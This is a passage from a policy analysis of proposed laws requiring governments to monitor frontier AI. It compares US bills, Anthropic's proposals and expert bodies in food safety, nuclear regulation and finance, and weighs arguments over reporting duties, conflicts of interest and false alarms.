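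The committee may also find it hard to recommend caution. Kraus notes that the Pentagon's AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. The committee's chairs belong to the leadership carrying out this strategy.

Section 1533, a neighbouring provision, requires the Pentagon to assess the major AI systems it uses. The assessments are not due until January 2028, two years after the law passed, and they exclude systems that have fewer than 500 users a year or are still in research. These exclusions could cover some of the most powerful models.

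### What the bills would require

The four main proposals differ most in whom they would bind. The table compares their provisions on monitoring and testing.

| Proposal | Operative words | Money for the testing body | Ends after | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI's director "shall" "monitor and assess overall trends" in AI progress | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | 3 years | Discussion draft of June 2026; not introduced when Transformer wrote in mid-2026 |
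| H.R. 9363 | The director "shall" "assess trends" in AI development and "may" publish evaluations | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | 5 years | House committee advanced it on 25 June 2026; no later action listed by mid-November |
| Young-Cantwell bill | The centre's functions "include" assessing AI systems; no duty to follow trends | No sum in the section on the centre | No end date in that section | Senate bill of 2026; not known to have passed |
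| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers "shall" take part in government testing | Not reported | 7 years | Unveiled in autumn 2025; not known to have passed |

Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is the most ambitious of the three bills that deal with CAISI. CAISI's director would compare American and foreign progress towards "key milestones in advanced artificial intelligence" and report to Congress every year on any security-relevant abilities that AI systems have or could plausibly gain in the next few years. The EU panel has no such duty to look ahead. The bill would authorise a slightly larger budget than AISI's, but Congress would still have to vote the money separately.

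The draft would also require developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control of a model, within 15 days of discovering them. This requirement would probably have covered the summer's breaches if the models involved were above the draft's compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers would also need a licensed auditor, though according to Transformer they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

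The main obstacle to the draft is a clause that would override state laws on the development of frontier models. It could end California's law and the yearly review of that law's definitions. Most Democrats thought the clause was too broad, and according to Transformer, it left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, have since tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

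Obernolte's H.R. 9363, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), is narrower and has advanced further. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The bill would write the present arrangement into law, including the voluntary testing agreements, and expressly gives the director no regulatory or enforcement authority. Some committee members wanted much more money for the centre, but a House rule limited them to $20 million.

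The bill would let the centre appoint up to 15 technical experts at salaries up to the vice president's, which is above the ordinary federal ceiling but well below what AI companies pay. It would also allow, but not require, the Secretary of Commerce to study whether to move CAISI out of NIST.

H.R. 9363 would not have prevented the halt to publication in June, because it lets the director decide whether to publish. Both House texts require a yearly report to two congressional committees, but neither requires that report to be public. A year is also a long gap given the pace of progress AISI has measured on cyber tasks, and the America First Policy Institute's proposal for quarterly reports would suit that pace better.

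Both texts address the problem Transformer described. The director "shall be included" in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies, and "may" send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Such a law would have required the White House to include Fall in its discussions of Mythos if they were part of such a process. The White House could still have ignored his advice, because neither text requires anyone to respond to the centre's findings.

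The two texts also keep the centre's testing separate from regulation. When a company gives the centre information for the centre's work, governments may not use that information to regulate the related activity. This rule should encourage companies to be open with the centre. But if a voluntary test showed that a model was dangerous, a regulator would have to obtain the evidence again by another route. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can demand information in order to enforce the law.

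The Young-Cantwell bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would do the least for monitoring. It describes the centre's mission as helping companies and agencies develop voluntary good practice. The centre would assess AI systems using public information or information that companies volunteer. The bill requires a yearly report on the contributions of a consortium of outside partners, but not on what AI can do.

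A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would make testing compulsory and put the Department of Energy in charge of it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that did not comply could not release the model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department would have a year to propose a permanent oversight system, including continuous monitoring of computing power, and would update the plan annually. Like California's officials, it could propose a new threshold but would need legislative approval to adopt it.

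This bill contains by far the strongest duty to supply information. But the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho warns that testing before release is not enough, and that governments also need reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The Great American AI Act includes a standing system for such reports, but this bill does not. A law with both the duty and the reporting system would support monitoring better than either alone.

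### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January and that their leaders have called for AI legislation. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published five principles for such a law.

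Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, with evaluators working inside the companies. He wants the government to be able to block a model's training or release. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. These details come from AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises a column in Axios.

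Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies should slow down so that work on preventing harm could catch up. Commercial pressure makes it hard for one company to do this alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

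Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller rivals. Sacks had given reasons in October, when a draft bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. In a post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups.

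Sacks's objection to the threshold is reasonable, because Epoch AI expects many more models to pass 10^25 in the next few years, and a fixed threshold at that level would probably cover more companies each year. Legislators could largely solve this with a higher threshold or a revenue test, and the Great American AI Act already has both. The objection is therefore a better argument against that draft's definition than against requiring the largest companies to accept audits. Even sensible rules could benefit Anthropic if it can meet them more easily than its competitors, and venture capitalists such as Sacks have an interest in keeping start-ups free of them.

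Safety advocates, by contrast, said the October draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's proposed power to block training partly addresses that complaint.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception for the November proposals outside Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more receptive to limits in general, and called for strict ones on the same day as Anthropic, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. The two companies' support makes it less likely that only Anthropic would benefit, but all three are large, so it doesn't address the worry about start-ups.

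The proposed wait would also help only if a testing body could finish its work in that time. Sixty to 90 days is enough for evaluators who already have access, staff and suitable tests, as AISI largely does, but it is short for anyone starting from scratch, since the EU panel took 70 days to hold a meeting about the summer's breaches. CAISI would have to test several companies' models during overlapping waits, and at its present size it would probably have to choose which ones to test.

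## Statutory expert bodies in food safety, nuclear power and finance

In several older fields, the law requires an expert body to look for new risks. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has had this duty since 2002. Between 2021 and 2025, EFSA and its networks judged 26 issues to be emerging risks, which usually led to calls for more monitoring or research. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards has influenced the design of nuclear plants, but a 2025 executive order cut its work to the legal minimum. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the financial system, can make authorities act on its recommendations or explain why they have not. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by statute but stopped funding it in 1995.

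The three surviving bodies have different combinations of the duties to maintain, report, respond and supply.

| Body | Maintain | Report | Respond | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food authority | Yes | Yes, on emerging risks | No | Yes, for governments and EU agencies |
| Reactor committee | Yes | Yes, on licence applications | No general duty | Yes, for companies that want a licence |
| Systemic Risk Board | Yes | Yes, it must warn of significant risks | Yes, for recommendations only | Yes, for central banks and supervisors |

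### How food experts screen for new risks

Article 34 of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) requires EFSA to search systematically for emerging risks in food and feed. If EFSA suspects a serious one, it must ask member states, other EU agencies and the European Commission for more information, and they must reply "as a matter of urgency". EFSA must then send its findings to the Parliament, the Commission and the member states, but none of them has to act on those findings.

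The law is much stricter once a danger is plain. According to the regulation's consolidated text on EUR-Lex, a member state that learns of a serious risk from food must report it immediately through a rapid alert system and later report what it did. If member states cannot contain an evident serious risk, the Commission "shall immediately adopt" emergency measures, such as suspending sales. The Commission has no such obligation when the EU's AI panel sends it an alert.

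EFSA's *Emerging risks and horizon scanning* defines an emerging risk as one that comes from a newly identified hazard to which people, animals or plants may be significantly exposed, or from an unexpected rise in exposure or susceptibility to a known hazard.

*Emerging risks identification on food and feed* (Donohoe, Garnett and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-step screening process. EFSA picks out issues worth examining, finds data on them, and judges whether they are emerging risks. A standard briefing note sets out each issue, and experts consider how new the issue is, how sound the evidence is, how soon harm could occur, and how widespread and severe the harm could be.

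Two groups do most of the judging. The first, the Emerging Risks Exchange Network, brings together experts from national authorities and meets twice a year. It has 28 participating countries, six observer countries and 13 observer institutions (Bottex and Maggiore, 2026, *EFSA Horizon Scanning*). The second represents stakeholders such as industry and consumers.

In 2025, EFSA considered 55 topics, analysed 43 in depth and referred 25 to the two groups, according to *2025 EFSA Annual Report Emerging Risks and Horizon Scanning Activities* (Georgiev, Chobanov and colleagues, 2026). The groups judged four of the 25 to be emerging risks and four not to be. They wanted more information on the other 17, even after two decades of practice.

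### What the food authority found

The network discussed 63 signals at 12 meetings between 2010 and 2014, according to *Risk identification in food safety* (2017). The table gives the numbers for the five years to 2025. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from *EU experts identify two emerging risks; discuss other topics* (2024), and those for 2023 and 2024 from *EU networks identify seven emerging risks* (2025), both published by Food Safety News.

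| Year | Issues considered | Judged emerging risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18 | 8 |
| 2022 | 13 | 2 |
| 2023 | 32 | 5 |
| 2024 | 65 | 7 |
| 2025 | 55 | 4 |

In total, EFSA identified 26 emerging risks from 183 issues, or about one in seven. The yearly rates are hard to compare because the earlier reports counted issues that the groups discussed, while the later ones also include topics that EFSA dropped early. EFSA considered far more issues in 2024 and 2025 than in 2021 and 2022, but the number of emerging risks did not rise with them.

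All four emerging risks of 2025 were known hazards with new or increased exposure:

- resistance to drugs that kill parasites in farm animals
- bongkrekic acid, a toxin that can form in fermented food
- contaminants in plant-based and biodegradable food packaging
- the illegal use of a preservative called Cafodos to make old fish look fresh

The German and Irish authorities each submitted two of the four. A network like this covers what its active members notice, much as the EU's AI panel depends on which members have time. It may also find more concerns in the fields where its expertise is strongest. Contaminants and biological hazards made up the largest share of concerns in 2025. Food Safety News' *EFSA’s biological hazards work backed in survey* (2025) reported that a consultation on EFSA's performance, with 188 responses, rated its expertise highest in the same two fields. However, these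 may also be the fields where most food risks arise.

### What happened to the findings

After a fatal bongkrekic acid poisoning from home-fermented corn in North America, the experts recommended public awareness campaigns, training for doctors and monitoring for cases in Europe. They also recommended residue monitoring, research on drug resistance and more careful risk assessment of the packaging. Only the Cafodos case went to a body that could arrange enforcement, the EU Food Fraud Network, which might follow up with targeted inspections. Georgiev and colleagues note that the conclusions reflect the groups' discussions and are not official EFSA positions.

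A few signals have led to much more work. Before 2015, the network discussed ciguatera, a poisoning caused by eating fish that have accumulated toxins from algae. EFSA later supported a European project on it, whose first phase finished in 2021. The second phase began in August 2022 and was due to end in May 2026. The project's partners collected data on cases and fish, developed laboratory methods, and modelled how the toxins might spread around the Canary Islands as the climate changes. Over more than a decade, Europe has learned far more about this risk.

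It is unknown whether any of this prevented illness. In 2018, a working group that advised EFSA on the process (Donohoe and colleagues) found that EFSA had no way to estimate how much risk its work had avoided. Nobody had defined who was responsible for following up an issue, and EFSA did not rank issues consistently. The experts' judgements rested on limited data and were hard to reproduce. The group considered the networks the system's main strength, but thought they dealt with single issues over the short to medium term and might miss wider changes.

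The working group also explained that follow-up was so loose because legislators had not meant to set up a system for governing emerging risks, with defined roles and responsibilities. They required EFSA to look for these risks and left decisions to the officials who manage them.

EFSA has since added broader horizon scanning, which also covers new technologies and political change. In the second half of 2025 it picked up 12 signals. It was already dealing with six of them, dropped four, and kept bioelectricity and proteins designed with AI.

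The AI signal came from a news article about designed proteins that could evade the software used to screen for dangerous ones. EFSA's staff also saw a problem for the agency's usual work, because it often assesses a new food by comparing it with a familiar one, and a protein that has never existed in nature has no such counterpart. No validated method can predict most allergic reactions to these proteins.

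By June 2026, EFSA had asked the member states about AI-designed proteins and found that none was working on them. It planned to hire outside help in the second half of the year to map who had relevant expertise (EFSA, 2026). EFSA had noticed an important gap early, but expected to spend about a year finding out who could help fill it.

Its reporting has become faster. EFSA (2023) published the report on 2020 more than two years after that year ended, while the report on 2025 came out in July 2026, after about seven months. That lag is reasonable for most food risks, but it would be too long for AI's cyber abilities, given the pace of improvement AISI has measured.

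EFSA scans for plant pests even faster. Its software continuously tracks more than 3,500 pests across 32,000 sources in 79 languages, and EFSA publishes the most relevant signals every month. This works partly because staff have a list of what to look for. An AI regulator could track known capabilities in a similar way, but would need other methods to find unexpected ones.

### The reactor committee and its public letters

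The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews individual plants before they operate, so it has more direct influence on decisions than EFSA's networks. The U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation* limits the committee to 15 members with four-year terms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, appoints the members, who work part-time and report directly to the commissioners rather than to NRC staff.

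The committee puts its conclusions in letters to the commissioners. Its report on a licence application becomes part of the public record, except for classified material. The NRC may reject the advice, but anyone can see when it does.

Congress required this openness after the regulator overruled the committee. In 1956 the committee, which then had no statute of its own, reviewed the Fermi 1 reactor planned near Detroit. It told the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could operate there safely. The agency approved construction anyway and at first withheld the committee's report. In 1957 Congress established the committee by statute and required its reports on licence applications to be made public.

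Part of Fermi 1's core melted in 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. No significant amount of radiation escaped. The accident shows that the agency had reason to take the committee's warning seriously, but not that the committee had foreseen this particular fault, since its warning was about missing knowledge.

The committee had more success with larger reactors. In 1966, while reviewing Indian Point 2 in New York and Dresden 3 in Illinois, members worried that a melted core could break through the containment building if emergency cooling failed. The regulator set up a task force on the problem, and manufacturers strengthened their emergency cooling systems. The committee could insist on an answer because the companies were waiting for permits.

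The EU's AI panel has no such hold over developers, who can release a model without waiting for its opinion.

### How an executive order narrowed the committee's work

The committee used to choose some of its own subjects. An October 2012 archived copy of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page lists four purposes, including initiating reviews of general or plant-specific safety questions and advising on radiation protection.

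In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the minimum its statute requires. The committee's reviews must focus on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy". The NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page now defines the minimum as reviewing and reporting on new reactor facilities and proposed safety standards. The commissioners can still refer other work to the committee.

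Because the committee had a basis in statute, the president could not abolish it without Congress. However, the statute protected only the tasks written into it. Self-initiated reviews, the work closest to horizon scanning, are no longer on the NRC's list of the committee's tasks. The statute also sets no minimum number of members, so the NRC could leave seats empty without obviously breaking the law. In July 2026 it was recruiting for one vacancy, according to Nuclear News' *ACRS seeking new committee member* (2026).

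A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), would go further by making consultation with the committee optional for the NRC, which must now hear from it. The committee would review a licence application only if the NRC specifically asked it to. Members could propose a review but not start one themselves. Reports on applications would still be public.

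The bill's sponsor, Representative Diana Harshbarger, argues that Congress designed the system when reactors were largely untested and the regulator had few experts of its own. She warns in her office's *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* that reviewing nearly every application could delay new designs. It makes sense to spend less time on designs the committee has already examined, but the document gives no figures for how much delay the reviews cause. The bill would also let the NRC skip reviews of new designs, for which independent advice is most valuable.

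Current law implies a limited duty to respond to the committee. The section on temporary operating licences, which the bill would amend, refers to a document that NRC staff prepare in response to the committee's report. The section applies only to those licences and does not oblige the commissioners to agree with the committee.

### The Systemic Risk Board and "act or explain"

After the financial crisis of 2008, the EU created the European Systemic Risk Board through Regulation 1092/2010 to watch for dangers that supervisors of individual banks could miss. The president of the European Central Bank chairs the board, and most of its voting members are governors of national central banks. It has a scientific advisory committee, but its membership makes it closer to a committee of senior officials than to an independent scientific panel.

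The board must issue a warning when it finds a significant risk to the financial system. Where appropriate, it also issues a recommendation on how to address the risk. Recipients can include the EU, its member states and financial supervisors.

The duty to act or explain applies only to recommendations. A recipient must tell the board, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission what it has done and justify any inaction. The board grades the answers from fully compliant to non-compliant and can accept a well-argued refusal. If it finds an answer inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council, but it cannot fine anyone or impose the measure.

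Warnings carry no such duty, although a public one may embarrass its recipient. The board decides case by case whether to publish a warning, and publication needs a two-thirds majority. It can therefore warn privately when publicity might start a panic, but outsiders cannot be sure how many warnings it has given.

Housing has been one of the board's main subjects. In three rounds, published in 2016, 2019 and 2022, it warned 18 countries about their housing markets and sent recommendations to eight. In September 2022 it issued its first general warning about the EU's financial system.

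Germany's housing market is a useful test of timing. The board published a warning about it in 2019 and adopted a recommendation in December 2021. In January 2022 the German supervisor announced that banks would have to hold more capital by February 2023. House prices peaked in mid-2022 and then fell by about a tenth.

The warning came almost three years before prices peaked, early enough to be useful. The capital rules took effect more than six months after prices began to fall. Some of that delay was deliberate, because banks need time to raise capital. The German authorities had also been studying the market, so the rules were not solely the result of the board's warning. The fall in prices did not cause a banking crisis, but that is little evidence of whether the warning was right, because it concerned how vulnerable the system was, not when prices would turn.

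Under a similar rule for AI, the AI Office could still close an alert from the panel, but it would have to give reasons. Those reasons would be most useful if the office published them, or at least sent them to a parliament, because the panel has no way to put pressure on the office.

Central bank governors sit on the board, and their own institutions can receive its recommendations. This may make the board cautious about criticising those institutions, but the governors may also be more willing to follow advice they helped to write. Members of the EU's AI panel are outsiders, so they gain little from sparing the AI Office but have less influence over what it does.

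### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 set up an office to advise the US Congress on new technologies. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office produced about 750 studies on subjects from missile defence to genetic engineering. Congressional committees requested most of them, but nobody was required to respond to the findings.

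Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and the following year they ended the office's funding of about $20 million a year. Critics had also complained that the office's studies often took too long to help with legislation. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still has a legal basis but has had no staff or budget for over thirty years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has since taken on some of its work.

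The case shows that a legal duty to maintain a body does little to protect it if the legislature that imposed the duty also controls the funding. EFSA has a similar weakness on paper, because its regulation leaves the Parliament and the Council to approve its subsidy each year. In practice, EFSA would be harder to close because it assesses pesticides and other products that need EU approval, so cutting off its funding would disrupt decisions that companies and governments are waiting for. Congress could do without the Office of Technology Assessment because no decision had to wait for its advice.

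### Speed and access to data

These bodies had more time than an AI regulator has. A nuclear reactor takes years to license and build, so a part-time committee can study it before it starts up. House prices also rose over years. EFSA's network meets every six months, which would be too slow to follow the newest AI models.

Food experts also have better data on harm than AI researchers do. In a 2025 case, Finnish researchers measured arsenic in rice drinks and combined the results with consumption data to estimate the added cancer risk. Finland advised parents not to give children under six rice drinks as their main beverage. EFSA's network still wanted more information before deciding whether this was an emerging risk. Researchers have no equally settled way to convert an AI model's test score into a number of people harmed, because the harm depends on who uses the model, what they use it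 for, and which safeguards fail.

The most important difference may be who holds the data. When experts raised concerns about an antifouling chemical in farmed salmon, Norway planned to test 50 samples. Governments can sample fish without asking the chemical's manufacturer for data. Central banks and supervisors already collect the figures the Systemic Risk Board needs, and a company that wants to run a reactor must submit its safety case to the NRC.

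Article 34 works for food because member states have much of the information EFSA asks them for. With AI, developers hold most of the data, particularly on models they have not released, so copying the article would oblige governments to hand over information that most of them do not have.

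## Arguments for and against a legal duty to monitor

The case for compulsory monitoring is stronger for some of the four duties than for others. AI safety researchers and a think tank that wants less regulation both support a law to maintain an expert body. A duty on companies to supply information is more contested. The case is weakest for a duty to act on every warning, because most warnings about rare dangers are likely to be wrong.

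### Keeping an expert body in existence

In 2021, governments often learned about AI by convening experts when a question came up. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, thought this too slow and proposed that governments continuously measure the abilities and effects of AI systems, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. Ad hoc groups would still be useful, but officials would often need a steady flow of data to know when to convene one.

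Whittlestone, then at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Clark, of Anthropic, also made three predictions about what would happen without such a system. Companies would release harmful products that governments could not check. Surprised officials would write hurried, ill-informed laws. Industry would pay for its own measurement bodies, which would serve commercial interests. The US government's improvised decisions about Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in mid-2026 fit the second prediction fairly well, though they were executive decisions, not laws. The third looks only partly right. Outside groups did take on the measurement, but the ones governments now rely on most, METR and Epoch AI, are research organisations.

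Whittlestone and Clark asked for investment, not a statute. They came closest to supporting a legal duty when they remarked that a mandated government function is more likely to last than projects at think tanks and companies, which can be short-lived.

The America First Policy Institute has very different politics and goes further. Its March 2026 brief says the government should use horizon scanning for "proactive deregulation", removing rules before they hold companies back. It thinks the government could have done this with energy rules. It also wants CAISI to help fight foreign regulations, including the EU AI Act. Someone can therefore want the state to monitor AI closely and still oppose most AI regulation.

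The institute asks Congress to authorise both CAISI and the Bureau of Emerging Threats, a State Department office created in 2025 to anticipate how adversaries might use new technology as a weapon. It argues that an office without a statute struggles to hire, and that a new president can redirect or abolish it, as President Biden did with Trump's 1776 Commission. It would also have the law bar both offices from work on diversity, equity and inclusion, which could stop CAISI from testing whether models treat groups of people differently. Whittlestone and Clark also propose a permanent body, but such differences were among the first things they wanted governments to monitor.

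CAISI's recent history supports the argument for a statute. The administration removed one of the centre's heads after four days and stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Transformer expects that a statute would shield the centre from political influence and help it attract staff. But a duty to maintain the centre would still not require anyone in government or at the companies to listen to it.

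A statute also does not ensure that anyone appoints the members. The AI Act provides for an Advisory Forum as well as a scientific panel. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports that the call for Forum members closed in September 2025 and that the Forum still did not exist seven months later. Thirty-five organisations and researchers complained that they could not get a timetable. The debate on amending the Act had meanwhile relied on "reality checks" with a small and mostly industry-focused group. A deadline for appointments would help, but the Pentagon's steering committee had one, and by mid-2026 there was no public sign that the department had met it.

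### Whether the work duplicates what others do

Companies, AISI, METR and Epoch AI already measure frontier models, and Uuk reported that the AI Office presented its own review of capabilities and incidents in November. A finance minister could reasonably ask what another mandated body would add.

Whittlestone and Clark answer that a government should own the core data and choose the questions, even if it pays others to do much of the work. It would then depend less on outside groups, and its staff would learn enough to advise other departments. Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, makes a related point in an article that the Future of Life Institute summarises. AISI published its cyber tests of Claude Mythos Preview within six days, but it relied on the company's goodwill. The EU has legal powers but less technical experience, and Farrell wants it to have both, partly by strengthening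 its scientific panel.

Some duplication is also useful. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report gave different FrontierMath scores for the same month, and readers could notice the discrepancy only because both had published. But a second body that repeats the same public figures adds little. A new body would be easier to justify if it had access to data that others lack, or if it applied the findings to decisions a regulator has to make.

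### Experts' ties to companies and to each other

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) raised the problem of conflicts of interest before the EU panel had any members. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the European Commission, ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. The AI Act requires the AI Office to "actively manage" conflicts. ICCL objected, quoting David Michaels, a former head of US workplace safety: "conflict of interest cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." It suggested that experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead.

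ICCL also argued that if the panel is not objectively impartial, companies will be able to overturn decisions based on its work, as happened in a pharmaceutical case at the EU's top court in March 2024. This danger grows with the panel's influence, so it would be greater under a duty to respond.

Zenner, by contrast, accepts panel members with industry ties, such as research grants or contracts to test models, because the best people in the field often have them. He accepts this as long as a decent number of members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group. He worries more about generalists who know policy debates well but have a poor grasp of the technology.

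The dispute depends partly on how many qualified experts have no industry ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a 2020 finding that a large majority of computer science academics had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. If the same is true of AI specialists, ICCL's rule would exclude most of the field. ICCL believes that public money supports enough excellent academics in Europe to fill the panel.

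Zenner's test works well for votes of the whole panel, such as the majority vote needed for an alert, but less well for company documents, which normally only three members may read. One compromised member among those three could do serious damage, however balanced the other 57 are. A strict rule for the three and a looser one for the rest would address much of ICCL's concern.

An appointment can damage trust even when it is legal. *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reports objections to the choice of Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, to advise the Commission on industrial uses of AI. Snabe is not on the scientific panel, and different rules may apply to him.

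Declarations of interest reveal less about shared beliefs. When the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) announced that Mantas Mazeika, one of its researchers, had joined the panel, it described the panel's mandate as "squarely within" its own objective. CAIS works to turn safety research into rules for powerful AI. Mazeika also contributed to a widely used test of dangerous knowledge in models, so the panel could end up judging a member's own work. Five panel members, including the chair, belong or once belonged to the same University of Cambridge centre. The chair and another member, Miles Brundage, co-wrote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI with Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

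None of this shows that anyone's judgement is corrupt, and the panel's members do not all belong to one school of thought. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, says that ten of the 60 members are affiliated with it. The evidence of industry influence is stronger for other advisory bodies. *Regulating AI* (2026), which examined US states' policy reports on AI, found that industry had disproportionate weight on the committees and that the reports largely left out the option of slowing or refusing AI. Publishing minority opinions would help with both kinds of bias, since readers could see when a group with similar backgrounds had outvoted someone.

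### Requiring regular reports

Whittlestone and Clark identified the main weakness of their own proposal, which is that a government might create a "measurement body" that has poor links to the rest of government and produces information nobody needs for a decision. They recommended small pilot projects, each for a department with a clear question. A statutory reporting duty makes this failure more likely in one respect, because the body must publish on schedule even when nobody has asked it anything.

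Casper and colleagues discuss the same problem in companies' reports. They think documents improve when outsiders can examine them and courts can compare developers' safety records. Without that pressure, companies have a reason to write less down. The paper quotes legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help the other side in court. A monitoring body does not face the same lawsuits, but it would probably also write more careful reports if a parliamentary committee had to question its members about them.

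Critics can also object that panels work more slowly than the technology advances. The America First Policy Institute, which wants quarterly reports, observes that every month brings a new best model. If the time horizon for cyber tasks doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 1.6-fold between quarterly reports, 2.4-fold between half-yearly ones and 5.9-fold between yearly ones. A quarterly report would stay usable until the next one, but a yearly report would be badly out of date for much of the year. The EU panel held only two regular meetings in its first six months, and its members have other jobs, so they could hardly produce four reports a year without full-time staff.

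Regular reports address a problem that a one-off law cannot. Whittlestone and Clark point out that developers keep updating AI systems after release, so a system that met a legal standard last year may not meet it now. Definitions also become outdated. Casper and colleagues accept that compute and cost are poor proxies for risk, but think they may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate models well. On this view, a good monitoring body would eventually let legislators rely less on compute.

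Sensitive findings could leak, or help attackers if published. The America First Policy Institute would put the most sensitive material in a classified annex for readers such as the president's national security adviser and the leaders of certain congressional committees. Casper and colleagues would give authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version. EU panel members must keep company information confidential, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, and each has signed a declaration to that effect. These rules reduce the risk but don't remove it. Secrecy also prevents the public from knowing whether a classified report found nothing or officials ignored what it found.

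### Whether future risks crowd out present harms

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an article responding to the editorial, quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." The same objection could apply to a monitoring duty focused on frontier models if it drew money and staff away from work on discrimination, fraud or surveillance.

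*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which a total of 10,800 members of the public read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about current harms. Overall, respondents were much more concerned about immediate risks than catastrophic ones.

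This is good evidence about individuals' opinions, but governments have limited budgets, and it is harder for a small office to investigate two problems than for a person to worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction and says the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and expertise is unresolved. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

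*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions critics' claim that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment and faster development then made people more worried. It accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation.

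The International AI Safety Report shows at least one sign of the effect on institutions. When it narrowed its scope to emerging risks, it covered present harms less, though the UN panel covers some of the subjects it dropped.

A law can avoid this choice by giving the body a wider remit. Whittlestone and Clark's main example was a present harm, the unequal performance of facial analysis systems. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that commercial systems from five companies worked less well for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later the US standards agency, NIST, tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests continuously.

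Some sceptics about catastrophe also see a need for early warning, since a disaster they think unlikely could become more likely. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises a UK House of Lords report that called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. The report also said that catastrophe could not be ruled out and noted a lack of early-warning indicators.

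### False alarms and the duty to respond

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive, but it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm could be severe. The risk of counterproductive precautions is greater than it may seem because real dangers are rare, as an invented example shows.

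Suppose a panel examines 1,000 signals, of which 2% are real dangers. It correctly flags 80% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of the other signals.

- Of the 20 real dangers, it catches 16 and misses 4.
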